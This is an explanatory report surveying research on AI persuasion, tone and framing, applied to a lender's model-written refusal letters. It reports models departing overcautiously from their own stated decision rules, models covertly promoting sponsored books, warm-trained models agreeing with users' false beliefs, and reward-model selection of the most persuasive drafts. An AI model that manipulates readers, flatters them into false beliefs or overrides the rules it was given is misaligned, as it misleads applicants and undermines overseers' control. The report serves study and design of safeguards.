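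Tone can also help readers if it reflects the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues proposed a rule that chooses between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" according to the probability the model assigns to its answer. They tested it by reanalyzing only the ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the rule. In those ratings, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

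A lender could apply this by adding a confidence level to the decision record and having the program insert a fixed phrase for each level. If the record contains no confidence level, a confident tone conveys certainty that did not come from the decision layer.

The recorded level would also have to be accurate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, let people revise their answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing a model's answer, either alone or with the model's stated confidence. Both versions improved people's accuracy, by 5.6 to 7 points. Adding the stated confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy further, but people's overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, compared with 4.2 when they saw the answer alone. Sun and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, and the stated confidence was much too high. In the previous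 study, Steyvers and colleagues instead calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers.

### Summaries that change the tone

The experiments so far asked models to explain or persuade. A wording layer only has to restate what it receives, which is closer to writing a summary. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models' summaries change the tone of the original, using 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN.

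Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of frame whenever the two labels differed. This is a looser meaning of "frame" than in the psychology experiments, which used equivalent frames. Averaged over all the models, 26.42% of summaries changed the frame.

The paper's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested four models and found that they changed the tone of the original text in 21.86% of cases on average. Three of them changed 14.5% to 16% of the Amazon reviews, while Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini changed 34.5%. The average rose when the researchers added two newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B changed 27.8% of reviews and 45.9% of interviews, and Google's larger Gemma-3-27B changed 26.5% and 41.9%. The newer models were therefore no better at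 keeping the original tone, though all six are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

These rates probably overstate how often a summary misleads. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabeled 8% of texts independently, its labels for the original and the summary would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary changed the tone. That is close to the rate for three of the models on reviews. The mistakes are probably not independent, since a confusing review may produce the same wrong label twice, so mislabeling should account for fewer differences than this estimate.

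Some changes are also reasonable. In one review, a customer praises a tablet's apps and design, complains about its storage, and ends by returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions the praise, lists the faults and reports the return. The review was labelled neutral and the summary negative, but many readers would call the summary fair. One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that summarising always involves some choice of emphasis and that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues accepted that they could not say whether people would do better, but replied that what matters in practice is whether the models' rate of such changes is acceptable.

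UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* also reports an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or summaries of them and said whether they would buy the product. They chose to buy in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

According to the published abstract, people are 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, and it applies only to summaries the researchers picked because the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. In the first version's figures, that happened to about 4% of Amazon reviews. If those summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average rise is about 1.3 points. But in all four models, changes from positive to neutral were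 more common than changes to positive, so summaries as a whole might even reduce sales.

For a lender, the experiment is evidence about fidelity more than neutrality, because a positive summary of a negative review misreports the review. A checker that compared a letter's tone with its record could catch many such cases.

Asking a model to be neutral did little. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, including a prompt that told the model to be "an unbiased summarizer" and not to alter the sentiment. With Meta's Llama-3-8B, this prompt raised the rate of changed frames from 14.5% to 15.2% in Amazon reviews and lowered it from 21.9% to 21.0% in interviews. The best remedy for reviews, which made the model less likely to choose negative words, reduced the rate only to 13.6%, and it increased the share of summaries that favoured the beginning of a review over the middle from 7.0% to 18.4%.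 A lender that used such a remedy might get a more even tone but also a different emphasis.

### What a clean test would vary and hold constant

None of these experiments shows how much a wording layer can influence an applicant. The participants were guessing a stranger's income, so they had little to lose by being wrong. The effects on real applicants could be smaller, if people with money at stake read more carefully, or larger, if worried applicants are more sensitive to a discouraging tone. Each text was also a single message that readers couldn't ask questions about, so the results don't cover persuasion in open conversation.

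Another problem is the age of the models. GPT-3 wrote the false explanations and GPT-4o wrote the persuasive ones. Marusich and colleagues reran their prompts on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the three styles differed in broadly the same way on automatic measures of sentiment and persuasiveness, so they expect similar results with newer models. But no new participants read the text. A newer model might also be better at influencing readers without using language that automatic measures rate as persuasive.

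A cleaner test would start with real or realistic refusals and fix everything in the decision record. Every version of a letter would give the same outcome, reasons, figures and deadline, in the same order and at about the same length. Only the wording would vary. The lender would assign letters at random and compare four groups:

- a template that a person wrote;
- letters by a model with no instruction about tone;
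- letters by a model told to discourage requests for review as much as the checker allows;
- letters by a model told to encourage them as much as the checker allows.

The difference between the last two groups would measure how much influence the design leaves to the model. The second group would show how much of that influence an ordinary model exerts without being asked. The lender could repeat the experiment with models trained to sound warm, since training may affect the text differently than an instruction does.

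The main outcome should be whether people ask for a review, because what they say about a letter may not predict what they do. A short quiz could check separately whether they understood the decision and both reasons. The lender should also record which reviews succeed. Discouraging letters do less harm if they mostly deter people whose reviews would have failed than if they deter people the rules refused by mistake.

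If 20% of applicants normally ask for a review, the lender would need about 6,500 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2 percentage points. None of the experiments above was that large, though online studies with thousands of people are feasible. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) recruited 3,793 British and American adults to test whether AI advice reduces common errors of judgement, and found that the effect depended on how the advice was designed.

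Testing discouraging letters on real applicants could lead some of them to miss out on a loan. The lender could limit the harm by counting requests for the first two weeks, then sending everyone the same plain reminder while they still have time to ask before the 30 days run out. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the difference between the encouraging and discouraging letters grows as models improve.

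## Trials of persuasion by language models

A model that argues about politics in a chat has far more freedom than one that words a lender's refusal letter, because it can choose its facts, answer objections and continue for several rounds. Most trials of persuasion allow all of this, so their results are closer to an upper limit on how persuasive a wording layer could be than to a forecast. The trials are useful because they compare what makes a model persuasive, and a lender can remove some of those factors.

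### What made models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of trials, with 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom across three experiments. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Averaged over the conditions tested, agreement ended up about 9 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

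Some participants instead read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than messages did for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) further for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved them by about 7 points. A refusal letter is also a single message, so the lack of a conversation would by itself reduce the persuasive effect by only about a third. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found, in two studies of controversial issues in the United States, that neither interaction nor tailoring made messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

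The table compares the main ways Hackenburg and colleagues tried to explain or increase persuasiveness. An automated fact-checker rated each of the models' 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and those scoring above 50 count as accurate.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | −12.5 |
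| Reward model choosing the replies of open models | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 | No figure |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | −10 to −16 in the two most persuasive models |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | Larger models were more accurate if post-training was the same |
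| Personalisation | 0.4 | No figure |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 51% from post-training and up to 27% from prompting. The 27% is the rise from 8.3 points with a prompt only to be as persuasive as possible to 10.6 points with a prompt to use facts and evidence. The 51% probably refers to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9.

No version of personalisation added more than 1 point, even though some models received a participant's age, ideology, opinion and reasons for holding it.

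Model size had a clear effect among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but no reliable effect among models that companies had post-trained. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger.

The persuasive effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was only 8.6 points, though the two versions seem to differ only in their post-training. OpenAI has not published what it changed. A lender that accepts a routine model update could therefore get noticeably more persuasive writing without asking for it.

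### Picking the best of twelve replies

The reward model is the closest thing in these trials to a writer choosing among permitted wordings. It worked in four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which they had measured people's attitudes before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. This copy was the reward model.
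3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Hackenburg and colleagues count this filtering of the persuading model's output as post-training, though it leaves the model unchanged. With the filter, the small Llama model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone who can run a small model and has data on readers' reactions could do something similar.

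The filter helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, which leaves less to choose from. Consistent with this, the selection formula predicts a small gain when drafts barely differ. The researchers also think their method understates how much selection can help, because all the drafts at a given turn followed the same prompt, so the reward model never compared, for example, a story with a list of statistics.

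Which kind of training works seems to depend on the starting model. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions. They started with a Llama model they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect on readers by 0.30 standard deviations, while the same type of training had added almost nothing in the British trials. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments made no difference. Texts by GPT-4, which had no such training, changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

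### Information density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest change in attitudes. Storytelling and appeals to what other people think were less effective. Moral reframing, which ties an issue to the listener's values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive, and so did deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing.

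Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. When asked for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained.

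This is good evidence, but not proof, that making more claims makes a model more persuasive. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the claims, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more serious or better organised. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so it could be anything from slight to almost perfect.

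Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose, but the models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. Accuracy probably fell because a model trying to supply 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of ones it can state accurately.

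Trials around elections have had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The trials covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to the abstract, the effects on candidate preference were larger than those usually found for video advertisements. Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts and arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about the candidates' personalities. In all three countries, models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary campaign.

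### What remains when the model cannot add facts

Adding a claim is a decision about content. A letter that cited delays at other lenders to argue against a review would fail the completeness test, because the record doesn't cover other lenders. A wording layer restricted to the facts in its record therefore can't add claims, which is the strongest method researchers have found for changing attitudes.

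How much influence it keeps is harder to estimate, but the reward model offers one clue. In the open models, it raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 points of a 2.3-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from other features of the chosen replies, such as which facts they used, how well they answered the participant or how they were worded. The calculation is rough because 0.30 is an average across prompts, and it cannot separate the effect of better wording from that of better-chosen facts. But it suggests that selecting among replies can make a model more persuasive even when the number of claims hardly changes.

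*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite debaters, who wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each. The models normally wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited some of the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models' effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points.

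However, those slower, terser models still moved people by nearly 10 points. The experiment shows that limiting length is a useful safeguard, but the remaining effect is not an estimate of what wording alone can do, because the models chose all 12 of their facts. A lender would not allow that, and no condition restricted the models to a fixed set of facts.

A model that only words a program's decisions can still choose what to include and emphasize, unless the program controls that too. A shopping experiment gives an idea of how much such choices can influence people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. In the chat versions, software found five books to match each request and marked one at random as sponsored, and the model then presented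 all five. This resembles the lender's design in that a program picks the options and a model describes them.

| How the books appeared | Participants who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored book first, original descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to promote the sponsored book | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
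| Chat, model told to promote it without being noticed | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given 20%. The warning and label made no significant difference, and only 22% of participants who encountered the openly persuasive model reported noticing any bias.

The models praised the sponsored books, but the habits most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other four books and describing them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Salvi and colleagues did not control these habits, so a customer who was already leaning towards a sponsored book might have prompted some of them. Models also embellished the sponsored books much more often than the others, and occasionally made things up.

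The experiment therefore does not measure wording alone, but most of the damaging habits would pass a fidelity check. Suppose a refusal letter has to mention both a review and a smaller loan. A model could write three encouraging sentences about the loan and one short sentence about the review, with a warning about delays. If the record includes the delays, every statement is true and the letter mentions both options. A lender could require descriptions of similar length or use prewritten ones. Prewritten text worked well in the bookshop, where people who saw the original descriptions chose sponsored books at close to the rate for ordinary search.

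### Changing minds and getting people to act

All the trials except the shopping experiment measured what people thought. An applicant who believes that a review is worthwhile still has to ask for one, and the methods that get people to act seem to differ from those that change what they think.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with a model about something neutral. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

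The conditions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, prompting the model to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to sign raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments to larger ones by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

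Controlling the facts therefore gives a lender less reassurance. Planning and commitment need few facts, so banning a model from adding facts would limit its influence on what applicants believe more than on what they do. The completeness test still offers some protection, because a sentence like "Decide today which evening you will gather your payslips" is advice, and the record may contain no advice.

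The petition trials also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. Many refused applicants are probably like those supporters, since they want the loan and only need a reason to make the effort. But these trials tested only persuasion to act, and the greater danger in a refusal letter is that it talks people out of acting.

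### Tone, warmth and conviction

None of these trials held the facts fixed and changed only the tone. The British trials and the election studies varied facts and style together. As in the explanation experiments, a model given a new instruction about style usually changed its reasons as well.

The closest evidence comes from chats about giving to charity. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent studies that varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. These changes affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on their donations. This is another reason to measure what applicants do rather than what they say about a letter.

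Studies conflict on whether confident language is more persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human try to steer quiz takers towards one of two answers. People chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (45.7% against 35.4%) than for the right one (88.6% against 85.1%). Liu and colleagues found that Claude's messages expressed more conviction, which they think may explain its advantage.

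In the newer trial against debaters, models used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the people did. Controlling for these words did not reduce the models' lead. Sounding sure may matter more in a quiz, where a reader has little else to go on, than in a long argument full of evidence. If so, it may also sway an applicant who knows nothing about the lender's reviews, because that applicant is in a similar position to the person taking the quiz.

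Models also adopt a sympathetic tone without being asked to. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) had three older models reply to posts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Nearly every reply contained an expression of trust, often the phrase in the paper's title. Such expressions were rare in the human comments that had changed the poster's view. Crowdworkers who compared the two still judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases. These judgments are onlookers' predictions, and nobody tested them on the posters.

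### When nobody asks the model to persuade

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that was not told to persuade anyone, which is closer to how a lender would normally use one. About 420 people decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest with nobody. The model was given an explanation of the decision and told to stay on the subject, with no instruction to favour any outcome.

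People who talked to the model gave £25.80 on average, those who talked to a person gave £28.30, and those who got no advice gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant, even though participants found the model's advice much more convincing and trustworthy than human advice. The model wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers.

The likely reason is that the model went along with whoever it was talking to. In 87% of conversations it affirmed what the person planned to do. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. This advice did not match the model's own choice. When the researchers asked it directly how it would split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

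This is encouraging for a wording layer with no goal of its own, but the experiment was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. The £4.60 gap between the model's group and the group without advice has a 95% interval from roughly £10 less to £1 more. Agreeing with people can also have consequences. For example, an applicant who writes "I suppose there's no point in asking for a review" might get a sympathetic reply that confirms that belief.

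A model given the goal of raising money can substantially increase real donations. In the last of their experiments against human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children by explaining what a donation achieves. People could give any part of a £1 bonus. They gave 21 pence more after talking to the model than after a neutral chat, compared with 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers. The sums and charities differ from those in the lottery study, so the results are not directly comparable, but the difference in instructions is the most obvious explanation for the contrast. A model can also acquire a slant in training without any instruction, and the lottery study cannot show how common that is.

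### Whether stronger models persuade more

Trials up to early 2025 suggested that models were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between models and people was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied far more between studies than chance would explain.

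One of the seven, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no evidence that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, the subject and the format together, models did better in conversations than in single messages. But they warn that this analysis may fit noise, because it estimates several effects from only 12 results.

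The newest large trial had a different result. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their team ran conversations on ten British policy questions, using models that included GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models moved attitudes by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants, 7.2 for the winners of an online persuasion tournament and 8.3 for debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had picked the questions, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Their effect rose to 9.7 points after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the model that had beaten them. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

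Models have gone from persuading about as well as people to clearly outperforming them. The rise in their absolute effect is less certain. The best model in the 2025 trials moved people by 11.8 points on average, but that average includes conversations with weak prompts, whereas all the later models were given the prompt to use facts and evidence. The 2025 researchers also estimated that their most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training reached 15.9 points. Part of the apparent progress since the earlier comparisons with people may therefore come from better prompts and longer conversations.

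Where models have become more persuasive, the main reason seems to be that they give more information. The later models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 22 in the most persuasive conditions of 2025. Across 13 groups of people and models, the number of claims predicted almost all the differences in persuasion, and models had almost no lead over people who made a similar number of claims. Participants were poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

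When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less for a refused applicant, who has 30 days to ask for a review and may decide on the day the letter arrives.

There is no similar sign that stronger models are better at getting people to act. In the bookshop experiment, five leading models from five companies did not differ significantly in any version. Results in the petition trials were also broadly similar across models. All the models in these human trials are less capable than the best ones of late 2026, so a difference could still appear.

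Automated tests cover some newer models but rank their persuasiveness differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares the same 15 models on nine published tests, most of which use another model as the audience or the judge. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25.

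Some of the disagreement arose because models refused certain tasks, mostly ones involving manipulation, and so scored zero on them. More capable models tended to do better on tests of honest argument but not on most tests of manipulation. A developer's persuasion score is therefore weak evidence of how far the same model could slant a refusal letter. None of the nine tests measures how far a model can move a reader through word choice alone, with the facts held fixed.

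## Tests on models: tone changes answers and phrasing changes decisions

Wording can affect a language model as well as the people who read its letters. GPT-4o sometimes changed its predictions when Marusich and colleagues asked for a different style of explanation, and training a model to sound friendlier may also change its answers. A model that reads an application may reach different conclusions depending on how the applicant phrased it. Changing the tone is mainly a risk for lenders that use one model both to decide and to write. Sensitivity to phrasing also affects lenders with a separate decision program, because a model often fills in the fields that program uses.

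### Training models to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether developers can make a model warmer without changing its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT in a warmer, more empathetic and more informal style. They told it to keep the exact meaning and all the facts, and they compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. They then trained five models on the warm replies, ranging from Meta's small Llama-8b to GPT-4o itself.

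The original and warm models answered the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm models made more mistakes on all four subjects, from 4.9 percentage points more on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and probably describes the worst-affected cases.)

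Warm models were especially bad at contradicting people. When a question included a false belief, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London," their error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users expressed sadness without a false belief, the gap widened from 7.43 points to 11.9. Many people who write to a lender after a refusal are upset, and some are wrong about the reason for it, so a warm model answering them would often encounter both conditions.

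Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This suggests that the training had not simply damaged the models. The warm models also gave shorter replies, and shorter replies were more often wrong, but the effect was still 6.99 points after allowing for length.

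In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates were between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than those of the original models, so training on these conversations did not necessarily make a model less accurate. The researchers also used a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell three models that had not had this extra training to be warm. This had a smaller and less consistent effect, but it still raised one model's error rate by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

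### Whether warmth was to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, blame the retraining rather than the warmth. Casual conversations differ greatly from exam questions, so a model trained on conversations may get worse at exams whatever tone it learns. The researchers trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the replies unedited and once with warm versions. The table gives the change in score, in points, for two of the models.

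| Test | Llama, unedited replies | Llama, warm replies | DeepSeek, unedited replies | DeepSeek, warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | −27 | −23 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −3 | −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | −26 | −11 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −14 | −5 |

Training on the unedited replies did as much damage as training on the warm ones, and often more. This is a serious objection, but it does not explain why cold training left the larger models unharmed. Model size may be part of the reason. Shi and colleagues used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the smallest model in the other study was the only one there to lose general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations. Retraining probably harms small models whatever the tone, while warmth does some harm of its own in larger ones. However, a cold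 style isn't neutral, because directness may improve accuracy and so hide some of the damage from retraining. Training the larger models on unedited replies would be a better test.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth matters. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests and had GPT-4o write the replies either warmly throughout or in a tone that suited the subject, such as a firm one for correcting a user. Most of the losses disappeared. But on the honesty test, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the three models trained on warm replies scored 23, 9 and 13 points below the originals. All three models trained on varied tones did better than their warm counterparts. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

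Developers may be able to avoid part of the problem. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made models both warmer and safer, although their general knowledge fell slightly.

The models' answers changed even when developers changed only the style of the training replies, or nothing at all. For a lender, that result matters more than its cause. If one model both decides and writes, retraining it to write friendlier letters could alter who gets a loan, and standard tests might not reveal the change. It is also hard to predict whether scores will rise or fall. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama a warm prompt without retraining it, its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65% and its medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%.

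### What a fixed record changes

The models in these experiments had to find the answers themselves, whereas a wording layer receives them in a decision record it can't edit. The 7.43-point increase therefore doesn't measure how often a warm wording layer would misreport a decision. That rate is probably lower, because copying a reason is easier than recalling a medical fact.

The tendency to agree with users is a greater concern. Suppose the refused applicant writes, "I assume this is because of my lodger," and a warm model replies, "You're right, and I'm sorry we couldn't count that income." The recorded reasons are the applicant's debts and seven months in the job, so the reply confirms a false reason. The lender can avoid this in a first letter by showing the model only the record, but in open conversation the model has to read what the applicant says.

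If the same model reads applications and writes letters, training it for warmth could also change how it fills in the fields a program uses to make the decision. A lender that wants warmer letters should retrain a separate model that only writes letters.

### The right rule, the right numbers and the wrong decision

A model can also depart from a rule without anyone changing its tone. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and show their work. A player facing a bet can fold, call (match the bet) or raise it. The model first estimated its equity, meaning its chance of winning, and the pot odds, meaning the share of the resulting pot it would have to pay in order to call. It then restated this rule and gave its decision:

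- fold if equity is below the pot odds;
- raise if equity is more than 5 points above the pot odds;
- otherwise call.

In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its equity at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. Its rule required a raise, but the model called, explaining that raising was "not justified given the hand's marginal strength". It contradicted its own rule, with plausible inputs, in 218 of 1,928 decisions (11.3%). All but one of these mistakes were too cautious, and the stated equity was on average 19 points above the level for raising.

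Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of its hand. At a table where half the players had this instruction, those players misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for the others. Almost all their mistakes were still cautious.

Wang concludes that hedging language overrides the rule, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the mistakes occur. In the printed example, the hedging comes after the decision, so it may only justify a choice the model had already made. The mechanical instruction forbade hedging, but it also told the model that it "MUST raise" above the threshold.

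A model with the lender's rules in its prompt might list debt payments at 46% of income, restate the 40% limit, and still refer the case to a colleague because the applicant is "only slightly" over. A program that compares the two numbers wouldn't make that exception. Checking the model's action against its stated decision wouldn't help, because the two differed in only 0.7% of Haiku's cases. A checker would have to recompute the decision from the stated inputs, in which case the lender might as well let the program decide.

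The problem varies between models. DeepSeek-Reasoner, trained to work through problems before answering, misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of decisions. Its mistakes came mostly from poor equity estimates or from hands that were close.

### The same odds as success or failure

Models show framing effects similar to those in people. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice in 240 invented situations, such as whether to have a treatment, make an investment or pursue a refund. One version of each prompt gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and another gave the corresponding chance of failure, 40%. The models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

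The answer changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. It flipped between yes and no in only 0.63% of comparisons, and 98% of the changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a further test with three of the models, repeating an identical prompt changed the answer in about 7% of comparisons, while changing the frame changed it in about 34%.

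A move into "uncertain" can decide a loan, because the invented lender counts only regular income. Suppose one applicant writes that a lodger "paid on time in eight of the last ten months" and another describes the same record as "paid late in two of the last ten". If a model labels the first income regular and the second unclear, the program will count only the first applicant's rent. Applicants could also learn to exploit this, perhaps by having their own model try several versions of an application.

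In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a dilemma in which everyone alive must choose A or B, and those who choose B die unless more than half of people choose it. One version opens by stating that anyone who chooses A will survive. The other emphasises that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first version and 68.8% with the second. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's rose only from 25% to 35%.

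This 64.5-point gap probably exaggerates how inconsistent the models are. Only the second version mentions everyone surviving, and that version never states outright that people who choose A are safe, so the prompts differ in emphasis as well as wording. The best choice also depends on what other people choose. If everyone reads a text that makes B attractive, each reader has some reason to expect a majority for B.

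### Turning a request into fields

An input model's job is to put an applicant's words into categories. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to that job than giving advice or resolving dilemmas. Nine open models sorted legal problems, financial questions and medical cases into categories, and experts supplied the right answers. The researchers kept each request the same but changed the question about it. In one case, a person wanted to sue a national chain whose local branch had closed and asked which office to name. The experts classed this as a question about courts, but the model in the paper's example answered yes both when asked if it was a courts question and when asked if it was a consumer question.

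With a neutral multiple-choice question, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Naming the right category in the question raised this to between 70% and 90%, and naming a wrong one usually lowered it. The models answered every multiple-choice version correctly in only 1.4% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the model. This standard is harsh because each case had dozens of versions and one wrong answer was enough to fail it.

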